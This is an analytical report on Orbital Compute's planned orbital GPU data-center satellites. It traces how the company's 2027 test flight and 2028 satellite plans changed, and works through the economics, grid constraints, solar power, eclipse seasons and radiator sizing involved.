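# Orbital's planned GPU data-center satellites and the 2027 test flight

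## What a data center in orbit is and why companies want one

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that mainly does computing for users, most of them on Earth. Orbital (legal name Orbital Compute Inc.), a Los Angeles startup founded in 2026, hopes to build one from solar-powered satellites that would run AI models for customers on the ground. A first test flight is planned for 2027, according to The Next Web's *An ex-scooter founder raised $5M to build AI data centres in orbit* (2026).

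Much larger companies have the same idea. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the engineering and economics, lists Google, which announced its Project Suncatcher in November 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX, which has asked the US regulator for permission to fly up to one million data-center satellites. Small experiments have already reached orbit, including Starcloud-1, which another American startup, Starcloud, launched in November 2025. O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, describes it as a spacecraft the size of a small fridge, carrying an advanced chip from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors.

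### What the satellite has to carry

The computing happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. A GPU does thousands of small calculations at the same time. Running an AI model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into small calculations, so most models run on GPUs.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. To train a model, they pass enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question someone types. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results with almost no delay, whereas one chip or a few can handle each inference request independently. This difference matters in space because satellites fly some distance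 apart. GamesBeat's *Orbital raises funding and makes plans to put AI data centers* gives it as the basis of Orbital's design, and Forethought also expects the limited bandwidth between satellites to confine orbital data centers to inference, at least early on.

The chips need power, cooling and communications. A solar array generates electricity, and a battery supplies it during any time in shadow. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat. On the ground, moving air or water carries that heat away, but in a vacuum it has to travel to a radiator, a large panel that emits it as infrared light. Radio or laser links receive requests and send back answers.

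Modern AI hardware makes heavy demands on all of this. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A data center has to supply all of that power and then remove the heat it turns into.

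### An orbit with almost no night

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite in the lower part of this region circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. On most paths, it spends a good part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, where its solar array produces no power.

A sun-synchronous orbit keeps a nearly fixed angle to the Sun all year. It passes close to both poles. The Earth is slightly wider at the equator, and the extra mass there pulls on the satellite and slowly rotates the plane of its orbit. With the right altitude and tilt, the plane turns by just under one degree a day, or 360 degrees a year, which matches the change in the Sun's direction as the Earth travels around it.

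Mission planners can choose that angle, and for a dawn-dusk orbit they set it so that the satellite follows the line between day and night. People below see the Sun near the horizon, while the satellite has it off to one side for the whole lap and can keep its panels pointed at it. The sunlight is almost constant, but for some weeks each year a satellite in a low dawn-dusk orbit passes briefly through the Earth's shadow on every lap, so GamesBeat's description of solar power around the clock and no night is not quite accurate.

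Forethought estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit produces roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, where night, clouds and the atmosphere reduce the sunlight that reaches it. The orbiting panel can also be lighter because it needs no weatherproofing or heavy mounting.

### The shortage on the ground

Sunlight in orbit appeals to companies because electricity on Earth is hard to get. Euwyn Poon, Orbital's founder and chief executive, says in the GamesBeat article that "AI progress is being constrained by the grid", and the figures on demand give him some support. According to the IEA, data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more. The agency expects total consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity.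 Its newer projection, which Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) covered in November, is roughly 1,000. Orbital is therefore not exaggerating the problem when it cites 945 terawatt-hours, which DataCenterNews Asia Pacific compares with Japan's annual use.

These projections are uncertain. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are starting to use video generation and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. The agency also thinks shortages of equipment and chips have made the most extreme near-term scenarios less likely.

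The growth from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours a year over five years equals about 53 gigawatts of constant demand. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, describes a full plan for up to 88,000 satellites with a total of about 20 gigawatts of computing, which would cover less than two fifths of that growth.

Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to get it to the right places. Large data centers are hard to connect because each one needs so much power. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, part of a project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 median American homes.

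Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) collects several estimates of how long data centers wait for a grid connection. The property firm JLL puts the average in the main data-center markets at more than four years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found in July 2026 that developers in some US regions could wait as long as seven years. In Britain, Matthew Evans of the trade association techUK told a parliamentary committee that most operators face a wait of three to eight years. At the same hearing, a developer, Clinton Hasell, described a site in Harlow, north of London, that has land and planning permission but is not due to receive its next tranche of power until 2037. Harlow's wait is among the longest, and projects near spare capacity connect much faster.

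The grid queues also include a fair number of speculative projects. Britain's high-voltage grid had requests for 96 gigawatts when it stopped taking new ones in June 2025, with about 50 gigawatts requested by some 140 data centers. The demand queue had grown by 460 percent in six months, which the government took as a sign that developers were reserving places for projects without customers or money. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has since consulted on fees and milestones that would remove such projects. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues, including renewable power and storage as well as large users, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let in up to 1,600 gigawatts of that in the near term. A satellite company that compares itself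 with today's waiting times may find them shorter by the time it has anything to sell.

### Voters against data centers

Local opposition is the other source of delay. On November 3, 2026, 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in ten U.S. states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the vote went against the industry on all but one of the measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data-center development. People raised concerns about utility bills, water, noise and pollution with reporters and organizers.

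The measures vary widely in strength. Ohio had 21 of them. Five Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, while four others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Several votes in Illinois were advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Mahoney's summary is therefore too sweeping when it says that voters everywhere but Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. These were also places where people had already organized, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Still, opposition seems to extend beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

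### How good the argument is

A satellite does avoid the town council and the utility's queue. TechTarget makes the point that it needs no multiyear local permit and takes nothing from local grids or water supplies, and Johnston calls the slow pace of building energy infrastructure the biggest constraint on data centers on Earth. (A satellite needs licenses of its own, from other authorities.)

Poon goes further and says that electricity and cooling dominate the economics of data centers, but Forethought's cost model is inconsistent with that. It puts the five-year cost of a one-gigawatt data center on the ordinary grid at $37.6 billion, of which $25.6 billion is for computing hardware that the owner has to buy whether it runs on the ground or in orbit. Free sunlight can only reduce the remaining third, and a satellite operator also has to pay for the launch. The better argument for orbit,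 for now, is that chips sitting in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection earn nothing, and a company might pay extra to switch them on years sooner.

Space Daily points out that a small demonstration in orbit is not comparable to a 100-megawatt campus, whichever starts up first. Starcloud's figures imply about 230 kilowatts per satellite, so matching the campus would take about 440 satellites.

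Skeptics of orbital data centers can point first to the cost of launch. It is about $1,500 a kilogram today, and Forethought finds that orbital data centers would match the cost of those on the ground only at around $100. Heat is also hard to shed in a vacuum. Forethought's calculations suggest this is manageable, but nobody has yet deployed radiators with the necessary performance at that scale. Nothing can be repaired in orbit, so when a GPU fails, the share of solar panel and radiator that served it is lost too. Forethought assumes a loss of 9 percent of the computing power each year, enough to require roughly 40 percent more launches and supporting hardware over five years. Developers can also avoid the wait for a grid connection while staying on the ground. In the US, they are planning gas-fired power stations on their own sites, and about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing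 land or building, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such power by 2030, though turbines are scarce and a reliable supply takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center draws. Another option is off-grid solar with gas as a backup, which in Forethought's optimistic estimate costs $36.8 billion per gigawatt over five years, slightly less than a grid-connected data center.

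### Computing for space and computing for Earth

"Computing in space" covers two businesses, and the electricity argument applies to only one of them.

Some satellites process data that they or their neighbors collect. A camera satellite takes far more pictures than it can easily send down, and many of them show only cloud. With a processor on board, it can delete those and check the rest for forest fires, then send down a fire's location instead of a huge image file. *AI in orbit* (Lasserre, 2026) treats the move of such processing from the ground to orbit as already under way. Because the data is collected in orbit, processing it there would be useful even if power on Earth were free, and it may need only a modest chip.

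An orbital data center for users on Earth receives their questions from the ground and sends back answers. A data center in Ohio could do the same work if the state allowed it to be built, so the satellite has to be cheaper or available sooner. University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) lists both relief for strained grids and the processing of data in space as attractions of orbital data centers, but success in one is weak evidence for success in the other. Forethought notes that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, with twelve working satellites, has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. This shows that a language model can run in orbit, but not whether anyone on Earth would pay to use it instead of one in an ordinary data center.

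Orbital wants to serve users on Earth. So does Starcloud, whose planned constellation is mainly for inference. Johnston expects to have effectively a data center in space in 2028, or perhaps 2029 or 2030. Both companies will compete with every data center on the ground that has secured power by then.

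## What Orbital announced and how the plan changed in 2026

In April 2026, Orbital announced its first satellite, with launch planned for April 2027. Eight weeks after the announcement, the company assigned the 2027 flight to a much smaller experiment and moved the satellite to 2028. By then it was also discussing a constellation of more than 100,000 satellites.

### A scooter founder and his engineers

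Before entering the space industry, Euwyn Poon, who trained as an engineer and a lawyer, started the scooter-rental company Spin in 2017 and sold it to Ford a year later, according to SpaceNews' *Orbital raises $5 million to join orbital data center race*. In its first announcement, Orbital (2026) credits him with putting hundreds of thousands of vehicles in 100 cities and bringing in more than $100 million in revenue. Because Ford bought Spin so early, much of that growth probably came under Ford's ownership. Poon then began investing in AI infrastructure, where, by Orbital's account, he saw the power shortage coming.

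In an interview for Payload's *Orbital Raises $5M Pre-Seed to Build ODC Constellation*, he said that he had at first written off orbital data centers because the early concepts were for satellites the size of a football field, which robots would have to build in space. He called that "a pipe dream". Orbital instead wants to spread the computing over many satellites that a factory can finish on the ground and a rocket can launch a few at a time.

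*Orbital Proposes 10GW Space Data Center Network with 100,000 Satellites* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Poon compares this to running a scooter fleet, because in both cases the company improves the design with each new version. The comparison is fair for manufacturing, since a scooter company also buys identical machines in bulk, loses some every year and replaces them with a better model. But Spin could pick up a broken scooter and see what had failed, whereas Orbital will have only the data that a satellite sends down before it stops working.

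Poon has no space experience, so a lot depends on the people he hires. He told SpaceNews that his engineers come from SpaceX, Amazon Leo (Amazon's satellite internet network), the space-station company Vast, and the established satellite builders Northrop Grumman and Millennium Space Systems. He did not say how many there are or how senior they were. In June the company was still advertising for thermal, power, structural, electrical and manufacturing engineers, who provide most of the expertise needed to build a satellite.

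Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) described Orbital as five months old on July 9, which puts its founding around February. The company was therefore about two months old when it announced its first launch date.

Orbital's Los Angeles site, Factory-1, also seems to be at an early stage. In April the company said it was opening Factory-1 as a research and development facility. In June it described the site as a satellite assembly and testing facility in the South Bay, the coastal area south of the city's main airport, and said it was still developing it. Orbital wants to automate as much of the work there as it can. It would need to, because if each satellite lasts the seven years that Oladimeji reports, keeping 100,000 of them in orbit means building an average of about 39 a day.

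### April: a whole satellite within a year

On April 14, Orbital announced that it would launch a satellite named Orbital-1 in April 2027 on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket. The company wanted to show that a GPU can keep running in orbit and to test its protection against radiation, which can damage a chip or corrupt its calculations. Once it had shown that the hardware worked, Orbital planned to start running AI models on the satellite for paying customers.

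The company also said each of its satellites would carry a small cluster of Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin GPUs. Vera Rubin is the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, and Space-1 is a version for use in orbit. The announcement did not include Orbital-1's power or weight, or the number of satellites that would follow it.

The money came from Speedrun, the startup accelerator of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). An accelerator invests fairly small sums in very young companies and coaches them for a few months. Orbital did not disclose the amount at this point, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI satellite constellation startup Orbital gets funded by a16z* (2026). Andrew Chen, a general partner at Speedrun, called the company's idea "bold and radical" and said that the harder the problem his founders take on, the better. An investor with that preference can expect many of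 its companies to fail, so Speedrun's support is weak evidence that the engineering will work.

The April 2027 date left about fourteen months between the company's founding and its first launch. That is quick, but perhaps not unrealistic for a small test satellite, since Starcloud started in 2024 and had its first one in orbit by November 2025. The date would have been far harder to meet with a satellite anywhere near the size Orbital described in June.

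Orbital overstated its progress in the April announcement. It wrote that it "builds and operates GPU data centers in low Earth orbit" a year before it planned to launch anything. It also said that it was preparing an application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio and reviews their plans for avoiding debris. Orbital filed the application ten weeks later.

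### June: one GPU on a partner's satellite

On June 9, Orbital (2026) announced it had raised $5 million in a pre-seed round, the first outside money a startup takes, often before it has a product. Speedrun led the round, and fourteen other investors joined, including Basis Set, Human Element and Antler. The $5 million probably includes the money from April, since the lead investor is the same, but the company did not make this clear. Orbital called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than it accepted, and said a larger round would follow.

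The new money pays for a mission called Pathfinder and for the first work on Orbital-1. Pathfinder is a hosted payload: Orbital's equipment will fly on another company's satellite and use that satellite's electricity and other systems. The host satellite will launch on a Falcon 9 rideshare, sharing the rocket with other customers' satellites. Orbital says the flight will take place in 2027 but no longer specifies a month.

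According to Payload, the equipment consists of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, a type already widely used on the ground, and Orbital's own cooling and radiation shielding. Brown (2026) writes in *Orbital wants 100,000 data center satellites in space* that the payload carries a single GPU. Payload and SpaceNews both give 2028 as the year for Orbital-1, a date missing from Orbital's press release. That is a delay of nine to twenty months from April 2027.

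The aims of the 2027 flight changed along with the hardware. Pathfinder is meant to test whether the GPU works in orbit, how well it tolerates radiation, how hot it gets and how well the payload can send data to the ground. Orbital added the last two aims after April and removed paid inference. Under the April plan, Orbital's first income from computing in space looked possible during 2027, but it will now presumably come from Orbital-1 or a later satellite.

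Orbital did not explain any of this in June. The most likely reasons are money and time. Brown says a production satellite will weigh about two tons. At SpaceX's published 2026 price for shared launches, about $7,000 a kilogram, launching one would cost about $14 million, nearly three times what Orbital has raised. (The much lower figure of $1,500 a kilogram assumes a completely full Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket, so a customer with a single satellite cannot get it.) With a hosted payload, Orbital has to build only the box containing the GPU and can leave the solar panels, steering and radio to a company that already has them. This is a sensible way for a small team to start, though the flight will test very little of the satellite that Orbital eventually has to build, and any delay to the host satellite will also delay the test.

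In April, Orbital used the name Orbital-1 for a "test mission" with a small cluster of GPUs, planned for 2027. Since June it has used the name for its first purpose-built computing satellite, planned for 2028, so calling the change a one-year delay is a little too simple. It is unclear whether the 2028 satellite will be much larger than the one planned for 2027 or about the same size, because Orbital has given a power figure, 100 kilowatts, only for its later production satellites.

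Orbital has also become vaguer about its choice of chip. In April it wrote that each satellite "houses" Space-1 Vera Rubin GPUs. In June it was designing its systems around chips of that class, and by July, in Oladimeji's account of the plan, future generations of satellites "could" use them. Keeping the choice open is reasonable, because chips change quickly and the first full satellite is still at least a year away, but it means nobody outside the company knows which GPU Orbital-1 will carry.

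### From 10,000 satellites to 100,000

Orbital's June announcement included a long-term goal of more than 100,000 satellites with over 10 gigawatts of computing. On June 24, the company asked the FCC for permission to fly them. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), a public notice of July 31, lists an application from Orbital Compute Inc. for up to 100,000 satellites that would work together as a data center, in sun-synchronous orbits 500 to 850 kilometers up. The notice means only that the application passed a first check and the FCC will now consider it. As of early July, according to Broadband Breakfast, the FCC had not fully approved any company's plan for orbital data centers.

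Miller (2026), in *Orbital's Ambitious Plan to Revolutionize Data Centers in Space*, describes a smaller goal of 10,000 satellites and one gigawatt by 2028. The article came out on June 9, the day Orbital announced 100,000 satellites. Miller may have been using an earlier version of the plan. That would fit with Light Reading's *A startup called Orbital joins the data center space race* (2026), which describes the April plan as "thousands" of orbital data centers. The planned constellation probably grew tenfold in the spring, but there is little evidence for the starting figure. In any case, the 2028 date in Miller's article is very unlikely to be right, since Orbital now expects to launch its first full satellite that year.

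Both totals assume the same 100-kilowatt satellite. A constellation of 10,000 would total one gigawatt, slightly less than the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, and 100,000 would total ten gigawatts, equal to about eight such campuses. Orbital could reach the larger total without improving the individual satellite, but it would have to build and launch ten times as many.

Poon admits that this is a problem. He told SpaceNews that the full constellation "requires a massive amount of launch capacity" and that the company will get there "incrementally", as larger rockets come into service. The application is best read as a request for permission to expand later, since applying for 100,000 satellites commits Orbital to far less than ordering the parts for ten would.

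### The versions side by side

| | Announcement of April 14 | Announcement of June 9 and interviews | Application of June 24 and July reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What flies in 2027** | Orbital-1, a complete satellite, in April | Pathfinder, a small GPU payload, with no month given | The same payload |
| **Chip on the 2027 flight** | Apparently a small cluster of Nvidia Space-1 Vera Rubin GPUs | One Nvidia Blackwell GPU | One Nvidia Blackwell GPU |
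| **Whose satellite** | Orbital's own | A partner's, not yet named | A partner's, not yet named |
| **Aims in 2027** | Long-running GPU operation and radiation protection, then paid inference | GPU operation, radiation tolerance, cooling and data downlink | The same four tests |
| **First full satellite** | April 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| **Size of the constellation** | No figure from Orbital; "thousands" in Light Reading, and perhaps the 10,000 in Miller | More than 100,000 | Up to 100,000 |
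| **Total computing power** | No figure from Orbital; 10,000 satellites at 100 kW would make 1 GW | More than 10 GW | About 10 GW |

### Old dates and conflicting sizes

The April version of the plan is still easy to find. An undated GamesBeat article says Orbital-1 will launch on a Falcon 9 in April 2027. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Orbital*, an entry in a trade directory, gives the same launch date and repeats the company's line about operating data centers in orbit, so a reader could easily conclude that Orbital already has customers there. Reports that Orbital-1 will fly in 2027 describe the plan as it stood before June.

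Later coverage gives the correct order of events but is sometimes imprecise about the hardware. Oladimeji calls the 2027 test a "prototype satellite", which suggests that Orbital is building the spacecraft. Kuper, in *Orbital unveils ambitious plan for 100k-satellite constellation*, and Tarre (2026), in *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites*, correctly describe it as a hosted payload.

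Reports differ more seriously on the size of the production satellites. Poon told Payload that each would be about the size of a fridge, with solar arrays the size of a tennis court. Brown writes that each satellite spans about 100 meters, while Oladimeji gives 100 meters as the size of the radiators. A tennis court is only about 24 meters long. The figures could still be compatible if the tennis court describes the array's area and the 100 meters its length, since a strip 100 meters long and 2.6 meters wide has the same area as a court. Brown and Oladimeji may also have applied a single figure to different parts of the satellite. SpaceNews noted in June that Orbital had not disclosed the spacecraft's mass or the size of its arrays and radiators.

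If the 100-meter figure is right, Orbital's satellites, which Payload calls "relatively smaller," would be about as long as the football field that first put Poon off the idea. They would be much narrower, and a wing that unfolds by itself needs no robots to assemble it. The satellites would still be large by ordinary standards, and Poon said in June that nobody had ever attempted a constellation of this scale with satellites of this size.

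The power figure is similarly ambiguous. Orbital writes of 100 kilowatts of computing power per satellite, but Payload and Brown say the solar arrays generate 100 kilowatts. If they are right, the chips will get somewhat less, because the radios, laser links and the rest of the spacecraft also need electricity. The constellation's 10 gigawatts would shrink in proportion.

SiliconANGLE's article gives the satellites' altitude as 1,200 miles, or about 1,900 kilometers, but then quotes Poon as saying 500 to 600 kilometers. The larger number is close to the upper limit of low Earth orbit and may have come from a general definition of the term. Orbital formally asked for 500 to 850 kilometers, according to the FCC notice. That range applies to the constellation, while Pathfinder will fly at its host satellite's altitude.

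### The 2027 flight as of December 2026

The FCC notice of July 31 is the most recent dated record found of Orbital's plans. A limited search of news up to early December 2026 found no named host satellite, launch contract, customer, new funding or change to the launch date. As far as outsiders can tell, Pathfinder is still due to fly in 2027 and Orbital-1 in 2028.

This silence is only weak evidence of trouble. The owner of a host satellite often books the launch, so Orbital may never need its own launch contract, and a startup can sign a partner months before announcing it. The launch date also no longer specifies a month, so a flight in December 2027 would still be on time. SpaceX has been flying shared Falcon 9 missions several times a year, so a payload that misses one might wait only a few months for another, if its host satellite can also switch to the later mission.

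Still, less than thirteen months remain. Before a launch, Orbital has to finish the payload, test it on the ground, and give it to the partner to install and check for interference with the rest of the satellite. If Orbital has not named a host by the middle of 2027, a flight that year will start to look doubtful.

Orbital-1's launch date is the less certain of the two. The $5 million covers only its initial development, and there is no sign yet of the larger round that Orbital said would follow. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August, fifty times what Orbital has announced in total, according to the law firm Milbank's newsletter, *Space Business Review August 2026* (2026). Unless Orbital raises much more money by early 2027, it will have trouble building a new kind of satellite in time for a 2028 launch.

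## Power and heat in a 100-kilowatt satellite

Each of Orbital's production satellites would collect about 100 kilowatts from the Sun and release nearly all of it as heat. The energy passes through the solar array, voltage converters, chips, coolant loop and radiator, in that order. Any power lost before it reaches the chips requires a larger array, and most of that lost power also becomes heat.

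Running chips around the clock in orbit is much harder than switching one on. Google's Suncatcher prototype carries four of the company's AI chips but has only about one kilowatt of solar power, and it can run one chip for roughly 20 minutes at a time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L* (2026). Adding solar panels would solve only part of the problem, because a satellite with plenty of electricity may still have to slow its chips down if it cannot keep shedding their heat, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026).

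### From sunlight to the chips

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface pointed straight at the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square meter. The best solar cells in common use on satellites turn about 30 percent of this into electricity. Cells cover about 90 percent of the array, and hinges, wiring and gaps take up the rest.

1,361 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 367 watts per square meter

At that rate, generating 100 kilowatts takes about 272 square meters of solar array. A tennis court covers 261 square meters, so Poon's comparison is fair for a new array with good cells.

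An array of this size receives about 370 kilowatts of sunlight. It reflects part of the 270 kilowatts it does not convert and radiates the rest as heat from its front and back. This heat never reaches the radiator, but it warms the cells, which lowers their output. Small pointing errors matter little, since an array that is 10 degrees off loses only about 1.5 percent of its power. Deployment is a bigger risk, because the array has to launch folded and one jammed hinge could halve the satellite's power from the start of the mission.

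The electricity then goes through the power electronics. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the efficiency between the array and the satellite's main power line at 88 to 95 percent. A second set of converters lowers the voltage to the roughly one volt a GPU needs, and the pumps, radios, lasers and thrusters also use power. If the second set of converters wastes 5 percent and the rest of the spacecraft uses 5 kilowatts, an array that produces 100 kilowatts leaves roughly 79 to 86 for the chips. Orbital's full constellation would then have about 8 gigawatts for computing instead of 10. If Orbital means that the chips themselves get 100 kilowatts, the array has to produce 116 to 125.

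Delivering 100 kilowatts at 100 volts takes a current of 1,000 amperes, which requires thick, heavy cables. A higher voltage allows lighter cables, but it also makes the solar array more likely to arc in the thin, electrically charged gas of low Earth orbit, and an arc can burn out a whole string of cells.

### Cheaper cells and aging

The 30 percent cells are expensive because manufacturers stack three semiconductors in each one. Forethought puts their price at roughly $50 to $100 per watt, against $0.20 to $0.50 for ordinary silicon cells, which SpaceX uses on its Starlink internet satellites. The cells for one 100-kilowatt array would cost $5 million to $10 million, at least as much as all the funding Orbital has announced. Silicon looks like the only realistic choice for a large constellation, and Forethought recommends it.

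Silicon needs more area, however. At the 20 percent efficiency that Forethought assumes, with the same packing, an array yields 245 watts per square meter, so 100 kilowatts takes 408 square meters. Silicon also ages faster under radiation. Forethought assumes a loss of 8 percent a year, so after five years the array would produce 66 percent of its original power. To still produce 100 kilowatts then, it would need an area of 619 square meters. To do so after the planned seven years, it would need about 730 square meters, nearly three tennis courts.

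The aging rate is quite uncertain. Forethought bases it partly on a 2025 study by Lupo and colleagues, in which silicon cells with very thin protective glass lost 10 to 15 percent in their first six months on small satellites. Thicker glass would slow the damage but add weight. The expensive cells degrade far more slowly. Those on the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3 lost about 1.4 percent in eight years.

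An operator could also let the satellite's computing capacity decline. Forethought expects 9 percent of that capacity to fail each year, which nearly matches the array's loss of power. If dead GPUs stop drawing power, the surviving ones might have enough electricity without much spare array area. Forethought mentions this possibility but has not modeled it. The operator would have barely half as much computing to sell in the satellite's seventh year as in its first.

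Existing arrays produce well under 367 watts per square meter. The eight original wings of the International Space Station, each about 35 meters by 12, can produce about 240 kilowatts in sunlight, or about 71 watts per square meter. Forethought lists the much newer Starlink V3 satellite at 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square meters, or 196 watts per square meter, after losses from packing, wiring and temperature. An array of that type would need 510 square meters to produce 100 kilowatts when new, and more than 900 to still produce that much after seven years. Poon's figure of a single tennis court therefore suggests either that Orbital intends to buy the expensive cells or that he was describing a new array under ideal conditions.

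### The dark weeks of a dawn-dusk orbit

Only a dawn-dusk orbit gets nearly constant sunlight. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator around noon and midnight spends about 35 minutes of every lap in the dark, more than a third of the time. Brown quotes Poon as saying that "sunlight is constant" in orbit, and DataCenterNews lists "uninterrupted solar energy" among the features that Orbital is designing its satellites around. But the FCC notice does not say that Orbital's sun-synchronous orbits would be dawn-dusk.

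A satellite in a low dawn-dusk orbit has a yearly eclipse season because of two tilts. The plane of the orbit leans 7 to 9 degrees away from the Earth's axis, and the axis leans by 23.4 degrees. Around one solstice each year, the two tilts add up, and the satellite passes behind the Earth near one of the poles. According to Turyshev, the satellite stays in sunlight as long as the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane is larger than arcsin(R/r), where R is the Earth's radius and r is the distance from the Earth's center to the satellite. This limit is 68 degrees at an altitude of 500 kilometers and 62 degrees at 850. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the angle drops below both limits, to about 59 degrees at the lower altitude and 58 at the higher one.

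At 500 kilometers, the eclipse season lasts about 15 weeks, and at its worst the satellite spends 23 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in shadow. At 850 kilometers, the season lasts about ten weeks, with up to 16 minutes of shadow per orbit. A dawn-dusk satellite would have to fly at about 1,400 kilometers to avoid the shadow all year. That is far above the range in Orbital's application, and the radiation there is much stronger.

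The satellite needs 38 kilowatt-hours from a battery to run the chips at full power through a 23-minute eclipse. It cannot use all of the battery's capacity, because deep discharges wear the cells out and the capacity shrinks with age. Values near the middle of Turyshev's ranges are 200 watt-hours per kilogram, discharge to half, and 80 percent of the capacity left at the end. With those values, each kilogram supplies 80 watt-hours, and the battery weighs about 470 kilograms. The array also has to recharge the battery during the remaining 72 minutes of the orbit while powering the chips. If the battery wastes a tenth of the energy, the array needs to be 35 percent larger than it would be in constant sunlight.

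Orbital could instead switch the chips off during eclipses. A battery of about 25 kilograms would keep the rest of the spacecraft running at 5 kilowatts, and the satellite would lose about 5 percent of its computing time over the year at 500 kilometers, or about 2 percent at 850. This looks like the better choice by a wide margin, and it fits Forethought's assumption that a dawn-dusk array works 95 percent of the time. But the chips and their solder joints would cool and reheat some 1,600 times a year at the lower altitude, and the repeated expansion and contraction can crack them. Other satellites would also have to take over the work during eclipses. Two groups of satellites could cover for each other, because those that cross the equator northward at dawn have their eclipses around December, while those that cross it northward at dusk have them around June.

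### Carrying the heat away

The vacuum around a satellite is a near-perfect insulator, as SatNews' *The "Physics Wall"* (2026) points out, and the chips are far too small to radiate 100 kilowatts themselves. They pass their heat to metal cold plates, and a fluid carries it to the large panels outside.

Ammonia is one candidate for that fluid. It carries a lot of heat for its weight and stays liquid down to about −78°C. On the space station, pumps push liquid ammonia through heat exchangers, where it warms, and then through tubes in the radiator panels, where it cools. If Orbital copied this design and let the ammonia warm by 10°C, it would have to pump about two kilograms a second to move 100 kilowatts.

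Boiling the ammonia at the chips and condensing it in the radiator would take far less fluid, because each kilogram would carry about 25 times as much heat. Such a loop can run without a pump if a fine wick draws the liquid back to the hot end. Many satellites already use small versions, which usually carry hundreds or thousands of watts, but nobody has flown one that carries 100 kilowatts.

Orbital may mean a wick-driven loop when it talks about passive cooling, a term that appears in Oladimeji alongside the 100-meter radiators. Reflex Aerospace (2026), the German manufacturer that Orbital chose in September to design its satellite platform, also says that the satellite will reject its heat "passively". But the word could have a weaker meaning. Forethought calls its own radiators passive because they have no refrigeration machine to raise the temperature of the heat, even though they include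 fluid loops and pumps.

Ammonia corrodes copper, the usual material for GPU cold plates, so Orbital would need plates of another metal or a second loop with a different fluid. To stay liquid at 40°C, ammonia must also be kept at about 15 times normal air pressure, which requires strong pipes and joints. A speck of debris can drain a loop by making a single hole. Engineers can armor the tubes or divide the system into several independent loops, but both add weight.

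In 2010, a pump module on the International Space Station failed and shut down one of the two main cooling loops. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. Orbital's satellites will have no crew, so they will need spare pumps on board or a cooling loop that works without pumps.

### How large the radiator has to be

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

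The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the radiating area, which is twice the panel's area because a flat panel radiates from both faces. T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.

With an emissivity of 0.9, a panel at 300 kelvins (27°C) radiates about 830 watts per square meter, so radiating 100 kilowatts takes about 120 square meters. At 320 kelvins (47°C), the same panel radiates about 1,070 watts per square meter, and 93 square meters is enough. Raising the temperature by less than 7 percent shrinks the radiator by more than a fifth because radiated heat increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature.

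The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. They slow down automatically at around 83 to 85°C, according to Forethought, and the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, which leaves a practical maximum of 40 to 60°C. One of Turyshev's examples uses 350 kelvins (77°C), which seems too hot for today's GPUs unless a heat pump sits between the chips and the radiator. Forethought concluded that heat pumps are probably not worth the trouble.

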